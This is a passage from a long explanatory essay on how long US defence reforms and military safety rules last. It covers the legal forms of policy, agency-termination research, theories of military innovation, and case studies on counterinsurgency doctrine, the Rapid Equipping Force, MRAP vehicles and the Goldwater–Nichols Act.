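# How long defence reforms and military safety rules last, in war and in peace

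## What reform and safety rules are made of, and what it means for them to last

Armed forces change under pressure, which may come from a war that goes badly, an accident that kills a crew, an impatient legislature, or a defence minister determined to push through a programme. The results are reforms, meaning new ways of fighting, buying or organising, and safety rules, which require people to check, test or hold back before they act. When the war ends or the minister leaves, the organisation has to decide, often without much discussion, whether to keep doing what others made it do. Durability means how far a reform or rule still shapes behaviour once the pressure, leader or budget behind it has gone.

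Do such changes usually outlive the pressure? Part of the answer lies in something rather dull, the legal form that the change took.

### The forms of rule, and who can undo them

A reform in the United States can take at least eight forms, and most large reforms mix several.

| Form | Who can undo it | How fast | Who must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (a law) | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber over a veto | Usually months, often through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law | Everyone, since Congress votes in public |
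| Presidential memorandum (a signed order to departments) | The president or any successor | A day | The departments that carry it out; no general duty to publish |
| Directive or instruction (standing Pentagon policy) | The secretary or deputy secretary for a directive, a senior official such as an under secretary for an instruction | 51 workdays on the standard timetable | The Pentagon offices with duties under it |
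| Memorandum (a signed order or policy statement from an official) | The signer, a successor or a superior | A day | Its recipients |
| Doctrine (official guidance on how forces fight) | The service that wrote it, or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs for joint doctrine | Often a year or more to rewrite, though commanders can neglect it at once | Nobody outside the forces |
| Office | Congress if a statute created it, otherwise the secretary | Slow to abolish under a statute, quick to empty | Congress, where it has to change the law |
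| Budget line | Congress, every year | It lapses unless Congress renews it | Congress, for larger shifts of money during the year |
| Contract clause | Both parties by amendment, or either one by refusing it next time | At renewal, or sooner by agreement | The parties |

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) publishes its procedure for issuing and cancelling directives and instructions. Its *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) allows 160 workdays for a new document, or 192 with an optional extra legal review. It allows 51 workdays for a cancellation, about a third of the standard time for a new document.

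The office that owns the text starts a cancellation. It must consult every organisation that took part in the last revision, and a government lawyer must find the cancellation legally sufficient. A chief of staff can approve it if nobody objects. Otherwise, the approval must come from an official at least as senior as the one who signed the original. The office can proceed despite objections, provided that the approving official gets a fair account of both sides. The Inspector General and the Director of Administration and Management, both inside the department, see every draft. The process does not require Congress to take part. Outsiders can find the cancelled text afterwards in an online database.

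A secretary who wants to act faster can order a shorter timetable or make policy in a memorandum of his own, which skips the whole process and which the department's website shows only to holders of a government access card. For urgent matters there is also a temporary form, the directive-type memorandum. A 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's rule let such a memorandum stay in force for six months, a later edition allowed twelve, and the current one allows two years, plus extensions.

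Routine review can also undo a rule. Under the 2026 procedure, each office must review its directives and instructions every year and confirm that they match the policies of the current administration. A safety rule can come up for rewriting simply because it doesn't match those policies, without a scandal or a campaign against it.

Statutes protect reforms better, but mostly they protect only a reform's existence. Congress created the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by law in 1983, so no secretary can abolish it, but the law does not protect the size of its staff. Congress also goes on funding some programmes after their legal authorisation has run out. *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure*, published by the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group that dislikes the practice, describes hundreds of these federal programmes.

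### Four measures of durability

All this makes "is the rule still in force?" a poor test on its own. Four measures do better together.

Formal survival means that the text or office still exists in law or policy, and it is the easiest to verify. Resources are the staff, money and expertise needed to apply the rule. When leaders withdraw these but leave the rule in force, the result is loss of capacity. Compliance is the share of cases in which people do what the rule requires. Many rules provide for waivers, which are permissions not to follow the rule in a given case. A unit with a waiver for a safety check has not broken the rule, but the check has still not happened, so waivers count against compliance. Effect is the difference the rule makes to what it was meant to change, such as the number of accidents.

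An invented example shows how different these can become. Suppose that after a fatal crash, a defence ministry orders independent engineers to inspect every software update for its drones before any unit flies with it. The ministry issues 100 updates a year, and 20 of them contain a dangerous fault. In the first year, the inspection office's 20 engineers inspect 95 updates, including 19 of the faulty ones. They catch all 19, so one faulty update reaches the troops.

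Five years later the rule's wording is unchanged, so its formal survival is perfect. Resources have fallen by 80 percent, leaving the office with four engineers. They check 20 updates a year and the other 80 go out on waivers, so compliance has dropped from 95 percent to 20. Four of the year's 20 faulty updates are among those checked, and the engineers, who are in a hurry, catch one. The other 19 reach the troops, compared with 20 if the rule had never existed. The rule's effect has fallen from 19 faults stopped a year to one.

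A practice can also outlast the rule that required it. If the ministry cancelled the rule, its engineers might go on inspecting because that is how they learned the job.

Real cases are harder to score because nobody knows the equivalent of the 20 faulty updates in advance, and nobody can count the accidents that a rule prevented. Headcounts and budgets are easier to find than data on compliance or effect, so they are often the best early evidence that a rule is at risk of failing.

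### How often agencies end

Even formal survival is less secure than people in Washington commonly believe. For *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) used the US government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had gone. Lewis prints the share as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. An earlier count by Herbert Kaufman had supported the belief that government agencies never die, but he worked from agencies that existed in 1923, and so missed every agency created later that had died before he looked.

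To find out what put agencies at risk, Lewis estimated a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the chance that an agency ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. The model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline risk at age t, each x is a circumstance (a war, a hostile president), and each β measures how much that circumstance matters. A coefficient of zero leaves the risk alone, and a negative one lowers it. For agencies with a statute behind them Lewis found a coefficient of about −0.7, and exp(−0.7) is roughly 0.5. In any given year, then, such an agency ran about half the risk of one that rested on executive action.

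Having a president from a different party than the one in office when an agency was created raised the agency's hazard of termination by about 67 percent. An agency created by a party that held both Congress and the White House was about 20 percent less likely to reach its tenth year if the other party later held both.

The study is a limited guide to military rules because it covers the whole federal government and leaves out offices too small for the manual, which would include many safety staffs. It also counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its people and some of its work continued elsewhere. Lewis notes that functions usually do move to another agency. His figures therefore measure only formal survival. They can understate how long the work lasts, because it may continue after an office closes, or overstate it, because a surviving office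 may do very little.

Programmes show a similar pattern. *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, from UChicago News, described research by William Howell and Christopher Berry on all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. The research found more cuts and eliminations when Congress changed hands. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told Grossmann, who hosts a politics podcast for the Niskanen Center, that this line of research puts a programme's risk of being changed or ended at 4 to 5 percent a year during its first decade, with the risk of termination alone at about 1 percent. At a steady annual rate, between a third and two fifths of programmes would be changed or ended within ten years. Patashnik said programmes that survive the decade are much more likely to continue unaltered.

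A leader hostile to an office can weaken it without abolishing it, and may prefer to. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, treat abolition as costly because politicians cannot reverse it and would have to pay for a replacement. On that reasoning, a leader who dislikes an office but might need it later would do better to keep it and cut its staff.

### What theories of military change predict

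Scholars of armed forces have mostly asked why militaries change. Their answers also imply something about what happens afterwards, but readers have to work out some of the implications themselves.

Barry Posen argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, that military change comes mainly from outside the armed forces. He says military organisations value predictability and independence, and keep doing what they know if left alone. They change when a serious threat frightens civilian leaders into intervening, often with help from a dissident officer who has the expertise the civilians lack. If Posen is right, reforms are at risk in peacetime, because the threat recedes, ministers turn to other business, and the services regain their independence.

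Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) examines how change happens within the officer corps. According to the blogger pbvinge's notes on the book, respected senior officers see that the security environment has changed and develop a new theory of victory, an account of how the next war will be won. They turn it into concrete tasks, then open promotion paths for younger officers who practise the new way of war. These promotions make the change last, because the younger officers eventually run the service. *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article that questions Rosen's conclusions, summarises him as holding that major innovation often takes decades and belongs mainly to peacetime, while the urgency of war favours adaptation. On Rosen's account, a wartime reform should therefore survive the peace if the officers who made their names with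 it win promotion, but probably will not if they retire as colonels.

A third group of scholars looks at organisational culture, the beliefs that officers share about what their service is for. Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) argues that civilians may set the limits within which an army must work, but that the army's own culture determines what its officers can imagine doing within them. A reform that fits the culture should last with little supervision. If a reform conflicts with the culture, officers will obey it grudgingly while they are supervised, then reinterpret it or let it lapse once supervision ends.

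Culture also has to pass from one generation to the next. In *Operational Net Assessment*, the military historian Williamson Murray describes how an officer corps loses the experience of a war as its veterans retire, unless military schools teach it to people who were not there. Without that teaching, the corps would forget perhaps about two decades after the fighting stops, even if nobody intended it to.

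These accounts are fairly easy to combine, despite the disagreements between their authors. In *Detecting the Need for Change*, Hunzeker and Harkness review the research on wartime adaptation, much of which credits front-line troops with the new ideas. They accept that units in the field will always experiment, but argue that widespread and enduring change still needs leaders at the top, who alone can divert resources, rewrite training and overcome commanders who resist. The theories differ mainly over whether a reform ends with the departure of the minister, the general or the last instructor who believed in it.

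Safety rules don't fit this pattern well. The officers Rosen describes rise because they have found a better way to win, and a rule that makes people stop and check offers no new theory of victory. Unless a service creates a separate career path for its safety specialists, its safety rules can't become durable through officers' promotions, the route Rosen considers most reliable.

### Patashnik on reforms that build their own support

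Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) comes from outside military studies. Its cases, as Brown University lists them, are domestic: taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government procurement. His premise is that the fight over a reform continues after it becomes law, because the majority that passed it will eventually lose power and its opponents will regroup. In the interview with Grossmann, he said a reform survives if it builds a coalition with a stake in the new policy, draws people into investments they cannot easily reverse, and divides its opponents or removes the institutions through which they worked. The reform is then hard to undo, even for later politicians who dislike it.

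Patashnik's model of a successful reform is airline deregulation, as Kelman (2008) recounts in *How to sustain reforms*. Deregulation abolished the agency that had defended the old system, drove the airlines that had profited most from that system into bankruptcy, and brought in new carriers that depended on the new system. Procurement reform in the 1990s did less well. It won over much of the career workforce and gave new technology suppliers a reason to support it, but the old interest groups survived and members of Congress still gained more from exposing scandals than from good purchasing. Kelman had helped to lead those reforms in government, so his agreement with Patashnik's mixed verdict carries some weight.

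Reforms commonly end in what Patashnik calls "smothering", where the reform stays on the books while later policies destroy its spirit. In the terms used above, the reform survives formally but loses its effect.

*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) gives analysts a checklist of warning signs that a policy will undermine its own support. One sign that Patashnik mentioned to Grossmann is a policy with scattered beneficiaries and concentrated short-term losers. Military safety rules match that description almost exactly. They protect soldiers and civilians who will never learn that a check saved them, but they delay programme managers who have deadlines and know which office is holding things up.

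The theory has limits. *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, an article on the health and banking laws of Barack Obama's first term, argues that a reform's power to reshape politics depends on circumstances and is contested, so even a well-designed law may fail to create the allies it needs. Defence ministries pose a further difficulty because no market can bankrupt a reform's opponents. The nearest equivalents are probably contractors whose business depends on the new rule, a profession with its own jobs and schools, and members of Congress who want the reports the rule produces.

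### What war does to reform and to caution

War speeds up reform because it exposes failures and gives leaders the power to act on them. Congress has historically given presidents wide discretion to reorganise the government for a war effort, and wartime leaders break up old offices as readily as they create new ones. This shows in Lewis's models based on party control, where agencies' hazard of termination during the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars was 2.4 to 2.6 times its peacetime level.

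A leader who needs a new unit this month will create it by memorandum and fund it with emergency money, because a statute takes too long. A successor can undo these arrangements most easily. Rosen's reasoning suggests that the unit is also vulnerable because there has been no time to build careers around it. The reforms that a war produces fastest therefore tend to have the least protection when peace comes.

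The same urgency weakens safety rules. In peacetime, a three-month inspection delays a programme by that long. In war, soldiers may die in the old vehicle while the new one awaits certification, so a commander who waives the inspection may well be right. But repeated waivers can lead people to treat the inspection as optional, even if each waiver was sensible at the time. By the time the fighting stops, the inspectors may also have moved to other work, and the rule has to be re-established.

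Pentagon officials can use a temporary memorandum to get equipment to the front sooner or to impose a new safety precaution quickly. Under the 2026 procedure, the grounds for issuing one include "a matter of urgent national security" and the need to "prevent imminent danger to life and health". The memorandum lapses after two years unless someone extends it or goes through the slower process of turning it into a standing directive or instruction.

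## Doctrine and equipment units the US Army built in wartime

The US Army has repeatedly had to relearn counterinsurgency, which means fighting irregular opponents who live among a population. *Doing What You Know* (Johnson, 2017) cites the historian Russell Weigley's observation that the Army began the Second Seminole War of 1835–42, the Philippine war from 1899 and the Vietnam War with almost no memory of earlier campaigns, relearned the tactics at great cost, and afterwards treated each war as an aberration. It had to relearn them again in Iraq and Afghanistan. During those wars, the Army and the Department of Defense also set up units and programmes to get equipment and advice to troops faster than their own procedures allowed, but most of these lasted no better than the doctrine did.

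### Counterinsurgency after Vietnam

The US Army had less to lose after Vietnam than people often assume, because pacification, the effort to secure villages and win them over to the South Vietnamese government, had always been a small part of the war. In fiscal year 1968 the United States spent almost $14 billion on bombing and offensive operations and $850 million on pacification and aid, about 6 percent as much. Robert Komer, who ran the main pacification programme, called it "a small tail to the very large conventional military dog". No one really knew how well it had worked, either. Officials estimated in 1970 that 93 percent of South Vietnam's people lived in relatively secure villages, but villagers caught between two armed sides had good reason not to answer surveyors candidly.

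Still, the Army dropped the subject quickly and deliberately. General William DePuy led Training and Doctrine Command, which writes the Army's manuals and runs most of its schools. Johnson recounts that DePuy gave three reasons for a fresh start: the war against light, elusive forces was over, the defence of central Europe against Soviet armour was again the main task, and the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 had shown how lethal modern weapons had become. In 1976 the Army published a new edition of FM 100-5, its main handbook on operations. FM 100-5 described battle against the Warsaw Pact as the most demanding mission the Army could receive, claimed that the same principles would apply anywhere in the world, and left out Vietnam and counterinsurgency altogether. General Donn Starry, who later held DePuy's post, said the Army had realised after Vietnam that it should not try to fight that kind of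 war again.

Counterinsurgency also faded from Army schools and careers. In 1980 the BDM Corporation, a contractor that studied the war's lessons for the Army, reported that the Army had discarded or degraded what it learned in Indochina, along with officers' interest in the subject and their incentives to pursue it. If Rosen is right that promotion paths make a change last, counterinsurgency was unlikely to last.

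Officers' education still had this gap in the 1990s, when the Army sent generals to keep the peace in Bosnia. Eric Shinseki, who commanded the force there, described a "roll-your-own situation", because the Army had no coherent doctrine for large stability operations. His successor, Montgomery Meigs, recalled that he had visited plenty of people beforehand, but that the Army never sat him down and told him what he needed to know. Peacekeeping differs from counterinsurgency but requires many of the same skills. Some expertise survived among the Special Forces soldiers who helped governments in places such as El Salvador and Colombia.

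### The second cycle, in Iraq

The Army went into Iraq in 2003 with a 2001 manual that was still based on the assumption that an army able to dominate land warfare could dominate any other situation. Within months it faced an insurgency, which civilian leaders were slow to admit. In 2005 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, who had other plans for the Army, corrected the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for using the word "insurgency".

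In November 2005 the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.05, in which Gordon England, the acting deputy secretary, told the armed forces to give stability operations a priority comparable to combat. These operations are meant to restore order, basic services and government during and after a war.

The counterinsurgency manual, FM 3-24, followed in December 2006. General David Petraeus led the work at Fort Leavenworth, with Marine generals as partners. Johnson regards the change of purpose as fundamental. Soldiers had trained to close with the enemy and kill him. Under the manual, they were to protect the population, a principle that also led commanders to tighten limits on civilian casualties. Some units in Iraq had already begun to work this way but lacked troops and institutional backing. They got both in January 2007, when President George W. Bush announced the "surge", a large reinforcement,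 and his new defence secretary, Robert Gates, gave Petraeus the command in Iraq.

The reform had very favourable conditions, with a directive and a manual behind it and the manual's chief sponsor in charge of the war, but much of what remained by the 2020s existed only in documents. The Defense Department reissued the stability directive as an instruction in 2009, then replaced it in 2018 with a new Directive 3000.05, which gives the State Department the lead and the armed forces a supporting role. The policy kept its number, but the parity it gave stability operations with combat has not lasted as well. The Army and the Marine Corps revised FM 3-24 in 2014, but the Army rewrote its main operations manual around large wars. MacKay's *Learning to Forget Lessons from Counterinsurgency* cites a commentator's count showing that the new edition mentions Ukraine 17 times and Afghanistan never.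 Word counts are crude evidence, but this one fits what Army leaders were saying openly.

Other armies also turned back to conventional warfare. Martijn Kitzen, a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, watched as the Dutch army's effort to learn from its four years in the Afghan province of Uruzgan stalled and the army rehired Cold War veterans to teach younger soldiers what they considered proper warfare. He blames a military culture built around decisive battle, and budget cuts after 2008 that led armies to protect their conventional forces first. He also blames senior commanders who had formed their views late in the Cold War and saw counterinsurgency as a mistake. Petraeus, though celebrated, could not offset all of this alone, and he retired in 2011.

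### Units that worked around the purchasing system

Before the Army buys equipment, committees normally approve a formal requirement and the Army writes the purchase into a budget plan years ahead. This works tolerably for tanks, but troops facing a new kind of bomb could not wait for the next plan, so officials created faster ways to buy equipment.

| | Start | Chain of command | Money | Output | What became of it |
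|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Equipping Force | 2002 | Army headquarters, then Training and Doctrine Command from January 2015 | Army funds, modest in later years | Thousands of problems addressed by 2013 | The Army closed it in 2021 |
| Asymmetric Warfare Group | 2006 | Training and Doctrine Command, at the time of closure | Army funds | Advice to commanders on enemy methods and how to counter them | The Army closed it in 2021 |
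| JIEDDO, the counter-bomb organisation | 2006, from an Army unit of 2003 | Deputy secretary of defense | Its own fund, more than $3 billion a year | Jammers, intelligence and training against roadside bombs | A larger defence agency absorbed it in 2016 |
| MRAP armoured vehicles | First contract in November 2006 | Marine Corps Systems Command, buying for all the services | Mostly emergency war appropriations | Nearly 28,000 vehicles ordered | Orders ended in 2012 and most vehicles became surplus |

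The Rapid Equipping Force grew out of a team that the Army's vice chief of staff chartered to find robots for clearing caves in Afghanistan. Soldiers had been clearing them with rudimentary tools and running into booby traps and grenades. The team bought and deployed some robots in less than 30 days, according to AUSA's *Rapid Equipping and the US Army's Quick Reaction Capability* (2015), a paper from an association that supports the Army.

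The U.S. Army's *The Rapid Equipping Force* (2015) describes the short procedure used by the office that followed. A commander sent in a ten-line form, the office decided within 48 hours whether to accept the request, and most solutions reached the unit within 180 days. In one case, described in the U.S. Army's *Rapid Equipping Force bringing swift solutions to Soldiers*, a brigade needed more trailers, the responsible programme manager had not budgeted for any, and the Rapid Equipping Force supplied 30.

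The Asymmetric Warfare Group mainly gave advice. It studied the enemy's methods in the field and passed what it learned to commanders. Defense One's *US Army To Dissolve Rapid Equipping Force, Asymmetric Warfare Group* (2020) quotes this mission from the group's website.

In January 2014 the Army's secretary and chief of staff approved the Rapid Equipping Force as an "enduring" programme. Defense Daily reported that the Army had set up a fast-innovation office in every conflict since 1944, when engineers in France devised hedgerow cutters for tanks, and had shut many of them after the major wars. The Rapid Equipping Force was kept, with modest funding through fiscal 2023.

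On 2 October 2020 the Army announced that it would close both units by the end of September 2021, two years before the planned funding ran out. The U.S. Army's *Army to discontinue Asymmetric Warfare Group and Rapid Equipping Force* (2020) attributes the decision to the service's turn to great power competition and large-scale combat, and to its analysts, who thought the people and resources would be most useful in the operational fighting force. The units' lessons went to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, and immediate support went to "other organizations", according to the statement quoted in Defense News (2020). The office had been "enduring" only in the sense that two leaders wanted to keep it, and their successors did not.

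The Army's reason looks weaker in hindsight. Quick equipping had come to look like a counterinsurgency tool because the Army built it during a counterinsurgency war. But when Defense News visited the Rapid Equipping Force a year before the announcement, the unit, by then in new, smaller offices, was rushing small anti-drone systems to the troops. Five months after the closure, Russia invaded Ukraine, and two large armies were soon fighting a war in which cheap drones changed faster than any budget plan could.

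The Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) had far more money and a patron near the top of the department. Improvised explosive devices (IEDs), or home-made bombs, caused between 50 and 80 percent of American deaths in Iraq from mid-2005 to early 2008. Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons (2009), in *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform*, trace JIEDDO back to a small Army unit of September 2003 whose motto was "Stop the bleeding". They credit JIEDDO and other measures, including better-armoured trucks, with reducing the bombs' effectiveness, measured by coalition casualties, from over 50 percent early in the war to under 10 percent by autumn 2007. Insurgents then needed five times as many attacks to do the same harm, but they increased their attacks by even more than that, and American deaths rose.

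The department moved JIEDDO's successor into the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2016. The counter-bomb work therefore kept a place in the department after the war, unlike the two Army units, but it no longer had its own organisation reporting directly to the deputy secretary.

### The MRAP from field request to scrapyard

A mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP) is a heavy armoured truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) reports that the department knew before the Iraq insurgency began that mines were the main threat to vehicles in small wars, that the flat-bottomed Humvee (the standard light truck) was vulnerable to them, and that V-shaped hulls could cut injuries by as much as 70 percent. Yet the department had drawn up no requirement and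 set aside no money for such vehicles in small wars.

On 17 February 2005 a Marine commander used the Marine Corps' process for urgent needs to request 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles. The Marine command that handled such requests was supposed to draft a course of action for a council of senior Marines to decide on. In June the commandant, the head of the Marine Corps, chose instead to replace every Humvee in the war zone with an armoured version already in production. The command then stopped work on the request in August, and the council never considered it. The armoured Humvee still had a flat bottom, and the Department of Defense Inspector General found that it did not adequately protect Marines from bombs under the road, which were becoming more common.

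Commanders in Iraq made new requests in May and July 2006, through a channel shared by all the services, for a total of 1,185 vehicles. The Marine Corps signed the first contract that November, 21 months after the original request, and ordered 144 vehicles.

Even after MRAPs were approved, they were not given priority. In March 2007 two senior generals told the House Armed Services Committee that MRAPs were an "unfunded requirement", meaning that the services wanted them but had not budgeted for them. One, General Robert Magnus of the Marines, also said that MRAPs could cut casualties by perhaps two-thirds.

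Gates intervened on 2 May 2007. He declared the MRAP the department's most important purchase, set up a task force to speed it along, and approved a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to put a programme's orders ahead of others. The department also paid to expand the production of steel and tyres. In *Defense Acquisitions*, Sullivan (2009) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, testified that nine companies got contracts, with a promise to buy at least four vehicles from each for testing. The department ordered thousands more before operational testing, in which ordinary troops try the vehicles in realistic conditions, had begun.

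Manufacturers had built ten MRAPs by the end of February 2007, 3,305 by December and 12,959 by September 2008. The programme reached initial operational capability, meaning the first units could use the vehicles as intended, in October 2007, 33 months after the Marines' request. By July 2009 it had produced 16,204 vehicles with about $22.7 billion of procurement money. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011) valued the MRAPs the department had acquired at more than $44 billion.

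Lamb and colleagues blame the delay on the process for approving requirements, not the purchasing system. Officers knew that the vehicles worked and even recommended them for Iraqi forces, but for their own services they preferred to wait for a future truck that would combine protection with mobility. JIEDDO might have pushed for the vehicles, but it had no authority to buy them, and its staff cared more about stopping bombs before they went off. In an internal Marine study, summarised in *Internal Study* by the watchdog group POGO, an adviser named Gayl is harsher, blaming a "Byzantine system" and the protection of entrenched programmes. The inspector general found no evidence of criminal negligence.

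In all three accounts, officials already had a fast channel but did not follow it through to the end. By 2007, Congress had been complaining about vehicle armour for years, but it took a defence secretary who made the issue a personal priority to get the vehicles built in bulk.

Not everyone agreed with him. *Of IEDs and MRAPs*, a 2007 paper from the defence think tank CSBA, warned against a simple solution to a complex problem and questioned how much the services should spend on one threat when they had to prepare for others. The retired general Barry McCaffrey called the MRAP "the wrong vehicle, too late". MRAPs were poor off-road and awkward in narrow streets. But according to the inspector general's report, a Marine in an MRAP was only a quarter to a fifth as likely to be killed or injured as one in an armoured Humvee. That estimate comes from field experience, not a controlled comparison,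 but the difference is large.

The critics had a better case about what would happen afterwards. *The 'OTHER' Acquisition Phase* (Caggins, Middleton and Merrick, 2014) described an Army plan to keep 8,585 of its almost 22,000 MRAPs, or about 39 percent. Inside Defense reported that General Raymond Odierno, then Army chief of staff, had told Congress that the service "simply cannot afford to maintain" the others. According to Time, the Marines wanted to keep 1,200 of their 4,000.

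Joy (2026), in *DLA saves Army millions with Italy in-country MRAP demilitarization*, reports that the United States approved thousands of surplus MRAPs for transfer to countries such as Poland and Croatia, lent hundreds to American police forces, and dismantled thousands more. In July 2026 officials were arranging to scrap 88 that had sat in an Italian depot for more than 15 years. They found a nearby scrapyard because sending the vehicles to Germany for destruction would have cost about half a million dollars each.

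The fast process also survived only in part. Sullivan thought its two biggest advantages, top priority and emergency war money, could not practically pass to other programmes. A top rating gives no advantage if every programme has one. He was more hopeful about habits such as using proven technology and keeping requirements to a minimum. The department did buy in a hurry again when it needed a lighter MRAP for Afghanistan's terrain, at a cost that GAO put at $12.5 billion. In 2012 it also issued a standing directive, 5000.71, which preserves a channel for urgent requests from the field, though the Marines already had such a channel in 2005.

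### Did the Army forget?

The Army dropped much of this by choice rather than forgetting it. DePuy and Starry explained in print why they were turning away from Vietnam, and the Army published its reasons for closing the two units in 2020.

The Army's own study of the Iraq war is the clearest recent case. Senior leaders commissioned it because they believed the Army had repeated the errors of Vietnam after failing to learn from them. According to Defense One's *The US Army Is Trying to Bury the Lessons of the Iraq War*, by an officer who helped lead the project, the team finished in 2016. While the Army was holding back the manuscripts, a colonel in the vice chief of staff's office told the officer that a study of Iraq did not fit the official story of a return to fighting great powers. The two volumes appeared online in January 2019, but the Army had diverted the money for printed copies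 and for discussion sessions with officers, and did not replace it. The writer has an obvious stake in his own book, but the delay of more than two years is a matter of record, and the colonel's explanation matches the Army's public line.

The case for all this is that armies have to choose what to prepare for. The Soviet threat in the 1970s was real, and the force that DePuy and Starry rebuilt seemed to win whenever the United States used it, until 2003. Kitzen deplores the neglect of counterinsurgency but concedes that Russia's return as a threat partly justifies the latest turn away from it. Maintaining 22,000 armoured trucks for a war that nobody plans to fight would be hard to justify to taxpayers, or to soldiers who need something else.

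MacKay goes further and doubts that the lessons were worth much. He argues that Petraeus and his colleagues did recover older ideas about counterinsurgency, but that those ideas failed in Iraq and Afghanistan. He would keep the lesson about when to fight such wars. Small Wars Journal's *Afghanistan, A History Already Forgotten* (2025) supports him, probably unintentionally, because some of the methods it praises should stay forgotten. It urges commanders to remember the American campaign in the Philippines and describes one programme there as "extremely successful". That programme included collective punishment and the destruction of crops.

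A shift in priorities explains the Army's treatment of the trucks better than its treatment of the study. Printing a finished book and holding seminars on it costs almost nothing compared with a vehicle fleet, and takes no tank crew away from training. In a 2026 Army Times article on preserving wartime experience, Peter Mansoor, a retired colonel who worked for Petraeus during the surge, gave the best reason to treat the two differently. He said troops can retrain for counterinsurgency fairly quickly, but educating a leader to fight such a war takes years. On that view, the Army can safely shrink its units and fleets when the threat changes, provided it keeps educating its officers.

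Mansoor thinks Army and Marine schools now sustain the lessons better than they did after Vietnam. Some equipment also became permanent. The Black Hornet, a tiny drone that the Rapid Equipping Force supplied, became a regular Army programme, according to SDQuébec's *US Army discontinues Rapid Equipping Force* (2020), a repost of a Defense News report.

Ben Connable, a retired Marine officer and defence researcher, told Army Times that "all of our irregular warfare knowledge is at risk of being dumped". He also said that people put too much faith in archives, which help only if somebody studies them. The Army's experience supports his point about archives. It has had a Center for Army Lessons Learned since 1985, but still had to relearn counterinsurgency after 2003.

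The veterans who could fill the gap will soon leave the Army. Many service members can retire after 20 years, so a lieutenant who joined in time for the 2007 surge can retire in 2027.

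## The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986

Counterinsurgency never had a secure place in the Army's promotion system. Joint work, which involves more than one service, was just as unpopular with officers, but in 1986 Congress stopped leaving it to the services' judgement. Under the Goldwater–Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act, an officer normally needs joint experience to become a general or admiral. The Act also changed who advises the president on war and who commands the forces that fight it. It is still law after forty years, though for much of the first fifteen the services complied only on paper.

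### Advice by unanimous consent

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the heads of the services and a chairman. Until 1986 they normally gave the president only advice they could all agree on, a habit that dated from the Second World War. Locher (2001), in *Has It Worked?*, describes an argument over steel for warships in which one member said the vote looked like three to one. Admiral Ernest King replied that the chiefs did not vote on anything that touched the Navy's interests. By the 1980s a paper from the chiefs' staff went through five levels of review, and any service could in effect block it at each one. James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, called the resulting advice "generally irrelevant, normally unread, and almost always disregarded". Locher led the Senate staff work behind the Act, so he knows the story well but has a stake in it.

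The services also kept their hold over operations, even after Congress legislated against it in 1958. The law took the service chiefs out of the chain of command and gave full operational command to the regional commanders, who run American operations in an area such as Europe or the Pacific. Twenty-five years later it was still on the books but had had very little effect. According to Locher, the services never complied with the provision that strengthened the regional commanders. After a bomb destroyed the Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, investigators found that 31 units had gone to the city without the knowledge of the American commander for Europe.

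The failed hostage rescue of April 1980 did most to expose the problem. Eight helicopters set out for Desert One, a meeting point in the Iranian desert, on the way to free 53 Americans held in Tehran. Six arrived, one of those broke down, and the commanders called off the mission. As the force left, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight servicemen died.

The services had made the operation harder than it needed to be, although helicopters can break down under any chain of command. No existing joint headquarters could run such a raid. The units trained separately and first met at Desert One. Colonel James Kyle, the senior officer there, recalled four commanders with incompatible radios and no agreed plan. Locher lists the 1983 invasion of Grenada among the setbacks too, although American forces took the island. He blames all the setbacks on poor military advice, divided command and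 the services' inability to operate together.

### Who opposed the bill

In February 1982 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General David Jones, told a closed congressional hearing that he had failed to reform the system from inside and that Congress would have to do it. The heads of the Army and Air Force supported him, but the heads of the Navy and Marine Corps were firmly opposed. By the middle of 1983 Jones and his allies had retired, and all five serving Joint Chiefs opposed reorganisation. So did the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and President Ronald Reagan.

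The Navy had objected to central direction since the 1940s, because it had a tradition of independent command at sea and feared losing its aircraft to a stronger Air Force. The Marines had feared being abolished. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, argued after the Act passed that relying on one principal adviser narrowed the advice political leaders received. Members of Congress also had reason to resist, because they had more say over where ships were built and battalions stationed when power was scattered among the services.

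The bill's prospects improved in 1985, when Senator Barry Goldwater, a Republican, became chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee and made it his priority, working with the committee's senior Democrat, Sam Nunn. A presidential commission endorsed many of the same ideas, and a new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral William Crowe, privately worked for the bill. Congress passed it in 1986 despite the department's continued opposition, more than four and a half years after Jones had spoken.

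### Three transfers of power

Congress made the chairman the principal military adviser to the president and the defence secretary. He may consult the service chiefs but doesn't need their agreement. The Joint Staff, which had answered to all the chiefs, now works for him alone.

Orders for operations go from the president to the defence secretary and then to the regional commander. The services recruit, train and equip the forces, but cannot move them into or out of a region without the commander's approval. Congress also let the regional commanders organise their forces, choose their subordinate commanders and suspend those who failed.

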